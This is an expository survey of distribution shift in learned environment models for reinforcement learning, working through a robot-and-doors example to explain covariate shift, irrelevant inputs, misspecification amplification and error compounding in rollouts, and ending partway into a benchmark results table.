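# Distribution shift in learned environment models, and when removing irrelevant inputs helps

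## Learned environment models, changing input distributions and irrelevant variables

A learned environment model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward, a number that scores progress on a task. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, fit such models to records of past interaction and then use them in place of the real environment. A model that works from camera images is usually called a "world model", but Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions jointly.

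The model is trained on records of one way of acting in one set of circumstances, but later queries often involve different behavior or circumstances. Its errors can then be far larger than they were on the records. Some of its inputs may also be irrelevant to the quantity it predicts. People often suspect that these inputs make the errors worse, so deleting them can seem like a simple fix.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) motivates a method called causal dynamics learning with the example of a robot in a room with two doors that it can open and a clock on the wall. The state is s = (A, B, C), where A and B are the angles of doors A and B, and C is the clock reading. The action u specifies which door the robot pushes and how hard, and the state after the action is s′ = (A′, B′, C′). Suppose a standard push opens door A by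 about 30 degrees, with some random variation, until the door hits a stop at 90. Then A′ depends on A and u, but not on B or C.

### Fitting a model and using it

In Zhu's notation, adapted to this example, the environment draws the next state from a distribution p(s′ | s, u), and a policy is the rule that chooses u. Nobody hands the robot this distribution. Its builders have a log of n transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the state that followed and the reward. They pick a class of functions, such as neural networks of a certain size, and search it for the function f with the smallest average squared error:

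(1/n) Σ (s′ᵢ − f(sᵢ, uᵢ))²

Many models instead predict a full probability distribution, and their builders choose the model that makes the logged outcomes most probable (maximum likelihood). Either way, this is ordinary regression with x = (s, u) as input and the next state as target. Most such models are dense, meaning that every predicted variable may depend on every input. For example, a dense model of the room can use the clock when it predicts door A.

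A program can use the fitted model to plan. It predicts the next state from the current one, feeds that prediction back in as the new state, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves the word "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment. PlaNet, one of the planning systems that *LaLa-World* (2026) lists, uses the cross-entropy method. It samples many action sequences, scores their rollouts, keeps the best few, and samples again close to those.

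The model can also supply training experience. Dreamer, for example, trains its policy on the model's rollouts. A more cautious variant mixes generated data with real data. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) compared robot policies trained on 200 real trajectories with policies trained on 100 real and 100 synthetic ones. Each synthetic trajectory kept the opening observation and recorded actions of a real episode that the world model had never seen, and the model generated the later camera and touch readings. On the physical robot, one policy averaged 0.694 over four tasks with the mixture and 0.731 with all-real data. The effect varied with the policy and the task, so other cases may not show the same small gap.

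The remaining use is evaluation. Testing a robot policy on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of a single system. The paper's alternative is a closed loop in which the policy picks an action, the world model predicts what the cameras would see, and the policy picks its next action from that prediction, until the task ends. A good evaluator ranks policies in the same order as real trials do. Across the seven video models studied, this agreement depended more on how faithfully long rollouts followed the actions than on how realistic the frames looked.

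All of these uses can give the model inputs unlike those in its log. A planner searching for the quickest way through door A will test hard pushes that nobody tried while collecting the data, and an evaluator is used to run policies other than the one that produced the log.

### Training and deployment distributions

P denotes the training distribution, which generated the logged inputs, and Q denotes the deployment distribution, which generates the inputs on which the model is later queried. Deployment includes a planner's queries while the robot stands still. The target is y, which in this example is the next angle of door A.

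Covariate shift means that the inputs change their distribution while the target responds to them as before:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

Suppose the robot collected its log in the mornings, mostly with door B shut, and now works in the afternoons with door B mostly open. Door A still moves 30 degrees for a standard push, so this is covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar medical example, in which two hospitals may serve different populations even though the relation between symptoms and disease is the same in both.

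Under concept shift the response itself changes:

Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x)

Somebody oils the hinge of door A, and the standard push now opens it by 45 degrees. The log then no longer matches how door A behaves, and more data from before the oiling would not help.

The classification depends on which variables are included as inputs. If a sensor had reported the hinge's stiffness, and the log had covered both stiff and loose hinges, oiling the hinge would only have changed the value of one input, which is covariate shift. Also, P(y | x) and Q(y | x) can only be compared at an input x that occurs under both distributions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this limitation by pairing training inputs with deployment inputs to minimize the total transport cost, then measuring how the target differs within the pairs.

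The density ratio records how much likelier an input is in deployment than in training:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

If door B is open in 10% of the logged transitions and 90% of the deployment ones, with everything else unchanged, then w is 9 for inputs with the door open and 1/9 for inputs with it shut. The expected value of any loss under Q equals the expected value of w times that loss under P. The ratio can grow without bound. In an example from Liu and colleagues, training inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and deployment inputs have density −log(x), so w tends to infinity as x approaches 0. If door B is never open in the log, P(x) is zero for inputs with the door open, and no finite weight can make up for the missing data.

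### Kinds of irrelevance

An input V is irrelevant to a target y if it tells nothing more about y once the other inputs are known. Formally, y is conditionally independent of V given the rest:

p(y | rest, V) = p(y | rest)

The next angle of door A satisfies p(A′ | A, B, C, u) = p(A′ | A, u), so door B and the clock are both irrelevant to predicting it, but possibly in different ways.

Suppose the robot collected its log at random hours, so the clock reading is statistically independent of the doors and the actions. The clock is then pure noise for predicting door A. Suppose also that people in the building tend to open both doors together. The angle of door B is then correlated with the angle of door A, and someone who could see only door B could guess A′ better than chance. Door B still adds nothing once A and u are known, so it is a redundant variable. Whether a variable is noise or redundant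 depends on the data rather than the physics. The clock would also be redundant if a caretaker opened door A at eight every morning, and it would stop being redundant if the caretaker left.

This vocabulary differs slightly from that of the older literature on feature selection. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, call a variable strongly relevant if removing it loses information even when all the others remain, and weakly relevant if it adds nothing to the full set but adds something to a smaller one. They call a variable irrelevant only if it adds nothing to any subset. Door B in the correlated log is weakly relevant in their terms. Yu and Liu (2004), in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, argued that screening for relevance is not enough when there are many variables, and added a separate analysis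 of redundancy.

John and colleagues also show why deleting several variables at once requires care. In their example, the target is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, is 1. A further input, X₄, is always the opposite of X₂. Either X₂ or X₄ can be deleted without losing information, but if both are deleted, the target can't be predicted better than chance. The same would be true of two exact sensors on the hinge of door A. A finding that one variable is irrelevant therefore holds only while the other variables are kept.

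The Markov boundary avoids this problem because it describes a whole set of inputs, the smallest one that makes all the others irrelevant to the target. There is exactly one such set if every combination of input values has positive probability (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*). Two exact copies of a sensor violate this condition. For squared error, an even smaller set can be enough. For example, suppose opening a window makes door A swing more erratically without changing its average angle. The window belongs to the Markov boundary of A′ because it affects the distribution of A′, but a model that predicts only the average angle doesn't need it.

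A task-irrelevant variable is a part of the environment that does not affect the reward, now or later. If the robot earns a reward for opening door A, then door B and the clock are both task-irrelevant. A model that has to predict the whole next state must still predict them, and the best predictor of the next clock reading is the current one. So the model needs the clock as an input for the full prediction, even though the clock does not help it predict door A.

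| What the model predicts | Markov boundary | Irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Next angle of door A | Door A, action | Door B, clock |
| Next angle of door B | Door B, action | Door A, clock |
| Next clock reading | Clock | Both doors, action |
| Whole next state | Both doors, clock, action | None |
| Reward for opening door A | Door A, action | Door B, clock |
| Reward for opening door A at 1 pm | Door A, clock, action | Door B |

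Wang and colleagues mention that a model without the clock cannot handle the reward in the last row. They similarly criticize models tailored to a single task, because a model that keeps only what matters for opening door A is no use when the robot has to open door B. Whether the clock is irrelevant therefore depends on the target.

### Why irrelevant inputs should do no harm

Keep the next angle of door A as the target, and suppose only the distribution of the inputs changes. For any predictor f, the expected squared error at an input x splits into two parts:

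E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y | x) + (f(x) − f\*(x))², where f\*(x) = E[y | x]

No predictor can reduce the variance term, which comes from the randomness of the door. The other term is zero when f equals f\*, the average outcome given the inputs. So f\* is the best possible predictor at every x, regardless of how often each x occurs. The excess error in deployment is the average of (f(x) − f\*(x))² under Q.

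Covariate shift does not change f\*, because f\* depends only on how the target responds to the inputs. (*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that the average response is the same under both distributions.) Because door B and the clock add nothing once A and u are known, f\*(A, B, C, u) is a function of A and u alone, so moving the clock forward six hours does not change the best prediction for door A.

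Whether fitting finds f\* depends partly on the class of models. A class is well-specified if it contains the true relationship and misspecified otherwise. Straight-line functions of the inputs would be misspecified for door A, because a straight line cannot represent a door that stops at 90 degrees. With a well-specified class and unlimited data, least squares recovers f\* wherever the training distribution puts probability. If the deployment inputs lie in that region, the excess error is zero, whatever the density ratio.

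Statisticians have known this for a long time. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, restate the classical result that covariate shift matters for learning a model's parameters only under misspecification. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, go further and prove, for a broad family of well-specified models with finitely many parameters, that plain maximum likelihood on the training data is as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor and given enough data. It needs no reweighting and no sample from deployment. (The theorem compares methods with each other; it does not promise that the error is small.)

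Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice of inputs. They assume covariate shift, the same range of possible inputs in training and deployment, and a learner that can approximate any average response. Under these assumptions, a subset of the inputs allows the best possible squared-error prediction in deployment if and only if it gives the same average response as the full set. Door A and the action together meet this condition. The full set, which includes door B and the clock, trivially meets it too, so by this criterion removing the clock gains nothing.

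Yet the same authors recommend the smallest sufficient set, arguing that relations among inputs are unstable and that superfluous inputs can do harm in deployment. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a dense model may mispredict door A when door B is at an angle, or the clock shows a time, that was not in the training data. Adding a clock to the inputs doesn't change the best possible predictor of door A, so the harm must come from the difference between that predictor and the one actually learned.

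## Why a predictor fitted on one distribution fails on another

Covariate shift leaves the best possible predictor f\* unchanged, so excess error in deployment has to come from the fitting. One cause is a misspecified class, in which least squares chooses the function that best fits the training inputs overall. Another is missing coverage, since two functions can match on every input in the log and differ on the inputs that matter in deployment. The third is noise in a finite log, which makes the estimate imprecise, especially where training data were thin. Collecting more data from the same distribution reduces only the error from noise.

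### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose door A is heavy and starts at rest. A constant push lasting x seconds turns it through an angle y, where y = x² in suitable units. This example ignores noise and the door's stop for now. The log contains pushes spread evenly between zero and one second, and the robot's builders fit a straight line to this data by least squares.

With unlimited data, the slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line also passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so its equation is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error on the interval from 0 to 1 is 1/180, which means predictions are typically off by about 0.07 on outcomes between 0 and 1.

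Then a planner tries pushes lasting one to two seconds. On that interval, the same line has a mean squared error of 241/180, which is 241 times its error on the interval it was fitted to. For a two-second push, the line predicts 1.83, but the door turns 4. A different straight line can still fit the new interval well. The best one is 3x − 13/6, and its error there is again 1/180.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the deployment error of any fitted model into three terms. In this example, the first is the mean squared error of the best line for deployment, which is 1/180. The second is the mean squared difference between the fitted line and that best line. They differ by 2x − 2, so this term is 240/180. The third is a cross term that measures whether the two errors tend to have the same sign, and it is zero for straight lines. Almost all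 the error therefore comes from fitting the line on the wrong distribution, not from the limits of straight lines. In nonlinear models the cross term can be positive or negative, so the two errors may add up or partly cancel.

In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) describe how, when the true relationship is curved, the slope and intercept of the best-fitting line depend on where the inputs lie. In the sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), they define a model as well-specified if its best-fitting parameters do not change with the input distribution.

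A test on held-out data can miss the problem if the log covers only a narrow range. The best line for x² on an interval of width h has mean squared error h⁴/180, so if all the logged pushes had lasted less than a tenth of a second, the held-out error would have been 10,000 times smaller. Including a small share of pushes from the new region doesn't fully solve the problem. If a tenth of the logged pushes last between one and two seconds, a line fitted to unlimited data still has an error of about 0.285 on those pushes, roughly 51 times the error of the best line for them.

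### Inputs that the log never covered

If the builders had fitted a quadratic instead, any three pushes of different durations would have recovered x² exactly, and the model would have predicted a two-second push correctly without one in the logs. Missing coverage is therefore harmless when the model class contains the true function and is restricted enough that data from one region determines the function everywhere.

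Neural networks are much less rigid. A flexible class may contain both x² and a function that follows x² up to 1 and then stays flat, as for a door that hits a stop. Both functions fit every push of up to one second perfectly. The class is well-specified for either door, but no number of short pushes can show which door the robot faces.

Networks often still make sensible predictions outside their training distribution. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained an image generator on pictures of circles that varied in size, color and background. They used four of the eight possible combinations for training, with 50,000 pictures of each, and the generator also produced accurate pictures of the other four.

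To study why, the researchers replaced the pictures with points near the corners of a cube and trained a small network to output its own input. A network trained near four corners also gave the right output near the other four. They then built networks to match it on the training corners but be wrong elsewhere, and these consistently had larger weights. The researchers concluded that the correct function is typically the simplest one that fits the data.

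One theorem covers fitting methods that add a penalty for complexity, such as the sum of squared weights. If the true model is simpler by a fixed margin than every rival that fits the training distribution equally well, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and the error is larger when the margin is smaller.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the wrong networks also had to fit 400 distorted examples, which would likely require larger weights. It shows that wrong solutions exist and that ordinary training avoided them in this case. Whether the simplest candidate is correct depends on the environment. For example, if the door hits a stop just after one second, preferring the plain curve gives the wrong answer.

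### Noise and the Fisher-information rate

Suppose the true relationship is a straight line and the builders fit one, but each outcome carries random noise with variance σ². If the log contains n pushes of up to one second, the expected excess error is about 2σ²/n on similar pushes and 14σ²/n on pushes of one to two seconds. The error is larger on the longer pushes because a mistake in the slope affects predictions more the further they are from the middle of the data.

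The 2023 theorem of Ge and colleagues on maximum likelihood in well-specified models gives the general formula for this effect. The model class assigns a density f(y | x; β) to each outcome, where β is a list of d parameters with true value β\*. The loss is ℓ(x, y, β) = −log f(y | x; β). The two Fisher information matrices are its average second derivatives with respect to the parameters, at the true values:

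I_S = E_S[∇²ℓ(x, y, β\*)], I_T = E_T[∇²ℓ(x, y, β\*)]

S (for "source") means that the inputs come from the training distribution, and T (for "target") that they come from the deployment distribution. Each matrix describes how steeply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. The excess error of maximum likelihood is of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S⁻¹/n is approximately the variance of the estimated parameters, and I_T converts errors in the parameters into loss in deployment. The trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product, which measures the total uncertainty the training data leave in the parameters, with each direction of parameter space weighted by how much it matters in deployment. Without a shift, I_S and I_T are equal and the trace is d, the number of parameters. In the door example, the trace is 2 without a shift, and the shift to longer pushes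 raises it to 14.

Ge and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood achieves this rate, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, once n is large enough. They also prove that no method can have a worst-case error over nearby true parameters below about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n).

In one example, a linear regression has d independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. In deployment, the means move by a vector α and the variance becomes σ², so the trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d. With ten inputs, unchanged variance and a shift of length 10, the trace rises from 10 to 110, and the robot needs 11 times as much data for the same accuracy. The amount of data needed before the bound applies also grows, from order d to order d³ for very large shifts.

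This formula does not include the density ratio. The ratio is unbounded in the regression example and infinite for the longer pushes, which never occur in the log, but the trace is finite in both cases. The predictor's error in deployment depends on whether the training data determine the parameters used there.

Return to the curved relationship y = x². A quadratic has three parameters and no misspecification error, but its trace for pushes of one to two seconds is 255. The approximate errors, leaving out a small contribution of the curvature to the noise, are:

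| Model fitted to pushes of 0 to 1 second | Error on 0 to 1 second | Error on 1 to 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/180 + 2σ²/n | 241/180 + 14σ²/n |
| Quadratic | 3σ²/n | 255σ²/n |

The quadratic's extra term adds σ²/n to the error on the original interval and 241σ²/n on the new one. The shift also multiplies the line's misspecification error by 241, so with σ² = 1 the quadratic becomes the better choice at roughly 180 examples on either interval. The shift increases the extra error from choosing the wrong model but doesn't change which model is better. This is specific to this example, where both errors have the same shape.

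### How a large density ratio multiplies approximation error

The guarantee for maximum likelihood fails when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues show that the estimate can then converge to the wrong model for deployment, even with unlimited data. Weighting each training example by its deployment-to-training density ratio corrects this in some cases. However, in a *TILT* (2026) experiment with a misspecified neural model, performance worsened rapidly as the shift grew, even with exact weights.

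For x², no straight line is good on both intervals, so one might blame the class. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that least squares can fail even when the class does contain a model that is good everywhere. They assume that some model f̄ in the class is never further than ε∞ from f\* at any input, and that the density ratio never exceeds C∞. The squared error of f̄ is then at most ε∞² under any deployment distribution. Least squares only guarantees, up to constants,

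C∞ε∞² + C∞ log(|F|/δ) / n

where |F| is the number of models in the class and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The term with n shrinks as data accumulate, but C∞ε∞² does not. The paper calls this effect misspecification amplification.

A predictor fitted on one distribution can fail on another even when the model class contains only two models. Suppose one model, f̄, is wrong by 0.05 at every input, so its squared error is 0.0025. The other is exactly right on 99% of the training inputs and wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 1%, so its average squared error in training is slightly below 0.0025. With unlimited data, least squares selects the second model. If all the deployment inputs come from that 1%, the ratio of deployment to training density there is 100, and the second model's squared error is almost 0.25, nearly 100 times that of f̄.

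A planner could easily run into this. The result covers deployment distributions chosen after seeing the fitted model, as long as the density ratio stays within the bound. Searching for actions with high predicted reward tends to find inputs where the model overestimates reward, so the planner's queries may concentrate in a small region where the errors are large.

Amortila and colleagues propose an alternative called disagreement-based regression. It compares each candidate f with every rival g in the class, but only at inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It then chooses the candidate whose loss exceeds that of its most successful rival by the least:

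minimize over f the maximum over g of (1/n) Σ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ} · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²]

With τ set to 3ε∞, or 0.15, the comparison in the two-model example excludes the 99% of inputs where the models differ by only 0.05. The rival is exactly right on those inputs, but that does not count in its favor. It is badly wrong on the remaining inputs, so the comparison favors f̄.

With this threshold, the method guarantees a deployment error of at most 17ε∞² plus a term of order C∞ log(|F|/δ)/n. In the example, the bound with unlimited data is 0.0425, compared with almost 0.25 for least squares. Because of the factor 17, the guarantee is better than the one for least squares only when the density ratio is above 17. Lowering the factor to 10 is possible but slows convergence.

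The method needs no data from deployment, but it appears to be computationally intractable, because the on-off threshold makes the objective neither smooth nor convex. It also requires the class to contain a model that is close to the truth at every input. If the class only contains a model whose error is small on average over the training distribution, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid amplification in general.

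### Consequences in reinforcement learning

Amortila and colleagues apply their regression to value functions, which predict the total future reward of an action and not the next state. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log, they assume that no policy under consideration visits any combination of state and action more than C_conc times as often as the log does. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Ignoring constants, the approximation error can cost a standard method this much reward compared with the best policy:

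ε∞ √C_conc / (1 − γ)

Disagreement-based regression removes the factor √C_conc, so with C_conc = 100 and γ = 0.9, the loss falls from 100ε∞ to 10ε∞. Another term, which accounts for limited data, still depends on C_conc but shrinks as the logged dataset grows.

The result depends on how one measures coverage. Earlier lower bounds imply that amplification is unavoidable under a weaker coverage condition. That condition limits how much the value functions' prediction errors can grow from the log to a new policy, but not how often the policy visits each state. Amortila and colleagues also study online learning, where the agent gathers its own data. Their method again avoids amplification if some single distribution covers every policy under consideration.

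When an environment has few enough states, its model can be a table that estimates the outcome of each action in each state separately. The table has no misspecification error for distribution shift to amplify, but the data it needs grow with the number of states, which rules it out for camera images.

Misspecification can also increase error when a model takes its own predictions as input. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate a sequence one step at a time, as language models do. If the model class is well-specified, their bound on maximum likelihood's error over whole sequences does not grow with the sequence length H. Under misspecification, the squared error can be of order H times that of the best model in the class.

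The pattern resembles that of disagreement-based regression. An estimator exists that avoids the growth, but it is impractical to compute. No method that simply adds up a loss for each step can avoid the growth. The theorems cover text generators and policies that imitate an expert, and are a close analogy for rollouts of an environment model.

### Assumptions that large neural networks strain

Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are so expressive that the well-specified case is approximately right. The amplification result is a reason for caution, because an approximation error that is negligible in training may not be negligible in deployment. With ε∞² = 0.0001 and a density ratio of 1,000, the limiting guarantee for least squares is only 0.1. Making the network larger reduces ε∞, but it also adds functions that agree on the log and differ elsewhere. Amortila and colleagues' paper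 contains no experiments, so it leaves open how common amplification is in practice.

The Fisher-information rate also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that I_S is invertible. Networks generally violate both conditions. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing any prediction. Ge, Wang and colleagues relax the conditions with their simplicity penalty. When I_S is not invertible, they use a pseudoinverse, which includes only the directions in parameter space that the training data carry information about. The penalty determines the parameters along the remaining directions, and the theorem assumes that it does so correctly. The theorem also assumes more examples than parameters, while many networks have far more parameters than examples.

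Models with more parameters than training examples are better understood when they are linear. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider inputs that vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. In this setting, ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, can fit the noise in the training data and still predict well. If the variation in the weak directions stays small in deployment, the error can still fall at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, as it would without a shift.

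Ridge regression can converge more slowly when deployment inputs vary strongly in directions that were weak in training. In one such case, its error provably falls no faster than 1/√n, whatever the size of the penalty, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error at best tenfold. Regression on only the directions that were strong in training recovers the 1/n rate in this case, provided that the target depends on those directions alone.

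Most theorems also apply to the exact minimizer of the training loss, while networks get their weights from stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps on random batches of data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze such methods in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*. They find conditions under which gradient descent is close to optimal, and cases in which the deployment error falls slowly until the sample reaches a critical size and then drops quickly. Their analysis covers only linear models and assumes that the same coefficients are best in training and deployment.

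For flexible model classes with no fixed list of parameters, theorists usually control the shift through the density ratio, and many assume that this ratio is bounded. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that unbounded ratios are quite common. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) replaces boundedness with a condition on the ratio's moments (the averages of its powers) and obtains guarantees for a family of smooth regression methods, even under misspecification. This condition allows very large ratios on rare inputs, but it still requires every deployment input to be possible in training. A two-second push fails that requirement if the training log only contains pushes of up to one second.

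## How a new policy moves an environment model off its training data

The lack of two-second pushes in a log causes problems only when the model has to predict the result of one. This happens when a new policy pushes door A harder than the behavior policy (the rule that chose the actions in the log) did. Harder pushes also leave the door at angles that the behavior policy rarely reached, so the states change along with the actions.

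Rollouts also cause distribution shift, because the model receives its own predictions as inputs. If it predicts that door A swings to 93 degrees, past the stop at 90, its next input is a state that cannot occur. Planners cause further shift because they tend to pick actions whose reward the model overestimates.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation*, prove that a policy's real return is at least its return in the model minus several penalties, which separate some of these effects. One penalty grows with the difference between the states the policy visits and those in the log, another with the mismatch between logged inputs and rollout inputs, and the last with the model's average error on the log. Ordinary fitting directly reduces only the last penalty.

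### From one-step errors to errors in return

A simpler bound shows how much a wrong model can distort a policy's predicted return. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R, and the discount factor is γ. The environment draws the next state from p, the model draws it from p̂, and V̂(s) is the model's predicted return for the policy from state s. V̂ therefore lies between 0 and R/(1−γ).

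Imagine running the policy in the real environment for t steps and then switching to the model for the rest. Switching at once gives the predicted return Ĵ, and never switching gives the true return J. Delaying the switch by one step changes only who draws the next state, so the total difference is a sum over single steps:

J − Ĵ = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ E[ Σ_s′ (p(s′ | sₜ, uₜ) − p̂(s′ | sₜ, uₜ)) V̂(s′) ]

The states sₜ and actions uₜ come from running the policy in the real environment. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives an equivalent formula under its usual name, the simulation lemma.

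The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Since V̂ varies by at most R/(1−γ), the inner sum is at most R/(1−γ) times the TV between p and p̂. The weights γᵗ⁺¹ add up to γ/(1−γ), which gives

|J − Ĵ| ≤ γR/(1−γ)² · E_π[TV]

E_π averages over the states and actions that the deployed policy π visits, with later steps counting less. The builders can measure the error only on their log. If no state-action pair is more than C times as likely under the deployed policy as in the log, E_π[TV] is at most C times the average TV on the log.

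With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the factor γR/(1−γ)² is 90. Without a shift, a training error of 0.001 therefore limits the return error to at most 0.09. With a density ratio of up to 50, this bound rises to 4.5, and the maximum possible return is 10.

The true error can come fairly close to this. Suppose a working door earns 1 per step and a jammed door stays jammed and earns nothing. Each hard push has a 5% chance of jamming the door, and gentle pushes never jam it. The model wrongly predicts that hard pushes never jam it either. If 2% of the logged transitions are hard pushes on a working door, the training error is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. About 1% of the logged transitions must also involve a jammed door to keep the density ratio below 50. A policy that always pushes hard has a predicted return of 10 but a true return of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, so the error is 3.1.

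### Why rollouts often do worse than the bound suggests

As a fraction of the largest possible return, the bound grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. Jiang points out that this is about the best one can expect from any method that learns from single transitions. Yet model errors are often said to compound badly over long rollouts.

His explanation is that many practical models don't control the total variation error in the bound. Training a probabilistic model by maximum likelihood does control it, given enough data and a well-specified model class. But many deep learning models output a single next state and are trained to minimize its squared distance from the logged one. If the door will stand at exactly 30 degrees and the model predicts 30.1, the squared error is tiny but the total variation is 1, its maximum. Such a model can also produce images that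 the real system never could, and its later predictions then start from an impossible state.

Small distances are enough if the predicted return changes smoothly with the state. For the states themselves, a similar argument shows when errors stay small. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error on the real trajectory, and suppose the model magnifies any difference between two input states by at most a factor L. For the same actions, the error after k steps is then at most

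ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Over 25 steps this is about 9ε for L = 0.9, 25ε for L = 1 and 472ε for L = 1.2. Small errors shrink over time for a door with strong friction, but they would grow for a robot balancing a pole.

### Logs from a selective policy

Even a single prediction can be badly wrong if the behavior policy always reacted to the state in the same way. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ball that a controller keeps near a height of 62.5. If the ball is at height y and receives a push a, its next height averages y + a. The controller's push averages (62.5 − y)/15, so it pushes harder the further the ball is below 62.5.

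In the log, y is therefore close to 62.5 − 15a, and the next height is close to 62.5 − 14a. A model can fit the log well with the true rule, y + a, or with a rule under which harder pushes leave the ball lower. An ordinary network fitted to the log got the direction wrong, predicting a lower next height when the researchers held the height fixed and increased the push. This happened because the controller had tried too few different pushes at each height. There was no confounder, since the height was among the inputs.

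Chen and colleagues propose to fit the model for the least favorable policy β in some set Π:

minimize over M the maximum over β in Π of E_log[ω_β(s, u) · ℓ_M(s, u, s′)]

The loss ℓ_M is the negative log-likelihood, and ω_β is the density ratio between the inputs that β would visit and those in the log. Without further restriction, the worst case would put all the weight on the single worst-predicted input, so the researchers penalize concentrated distributions. They estimate the worst case from the log and the current model because they cannot run β in the real environment.

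The practical algorithm, GALILEO, trains a policy to imitate the behavior policy and runs it inside the environment model. It also trains two classifiers to tell generated data from logged data. One takes the state, action and next state as input, and the other takes only the state and action. Comparing their outputs isolates how unrealistic the predicted next state is. GALILEO gives more weight to real transitions that the model reproduces badly, and rewards the model for generating realistic transitions.

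The ordinary network's error was much larger on data from controllers aiming at other heights than on the log it was trained on. GALILEO had a slightly larger error on the log but stayed accurate for the other controllers. The researchers also trained models of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, on data from one mediocre policy. Root mean squared errors were roughly 0.4 to 1.2 on that data, 1.4 to 2.4 on a mixture of data from other policies, and 2.25 to 4 on data from an expert. GALILEO did best on both unseen datasets, while the other methods' errors grew as training continued.

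These differences affected the policies trained inside the models. On a scale where 100 is the result of training in the real simulator, policies from GALILEO averaged 51.1 over three robots and episodes of 10 to 40 steps, while policies from ordinary models averaged 21.1. But every method failed on HalfCheetah, and with the standard 1,000-step episodes no model produced a reasonable policy for any of the robots.

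A test outside simulation took place at a food-delivery company, where staff paid couriers higher allowances when couriers were scarce. An ordinary model predicted that higher allowances would reduce the supply of couriers, while GALILEO predicted an increase. A policy planned with GALILEO's model raised the share of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points across six cities.

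### AnyGoal: the same physics with a new goal

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *AnyGoal* that expert demonstrations can leave the effect of actions undetermined. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a model can have zero error on the log by predicting what follows that action, regardless of which action it receives as input. A planner using this model would get the same prediction for every action in that state.

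Their benchmark, also called AnyGoal, takes four simulated tasks and adds eight variants with the same physics but different goals:

- TwoRoom requires the agent to pass through an opening between two rooms. In TR-Route it follows a triangular route instead.
- Push-T requires it to push a T-shaped block into a target position. In Avoid-T it must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T it places the block over the target, turned the opposite way, and in Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the target.
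- Insert-Peg requires a robot arm to insert a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg the arm moves around the box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out.
- Cube requires an arm to pick up and move a cube. In Cube-Hop the arm moves without the cube, and in Cube-Diagonal it grips the cube by opposite edges.

The researchers checked that each position, angle and action in the variants was familiar from the original task, so only the combinations were unusual. They trained every model only on the original tasks and planned with the same cross-entropy method.

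Five of the models work from images. LeWM and Sensorimotor WM learn to compress images and predict the compressed state. DINO-WM predicts the features of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three simpler predictors receive the true positions and angles, and the last column below shows results for the one with LeWM's prediction architecture. All figures are percentages of successful episodes.

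| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor WM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
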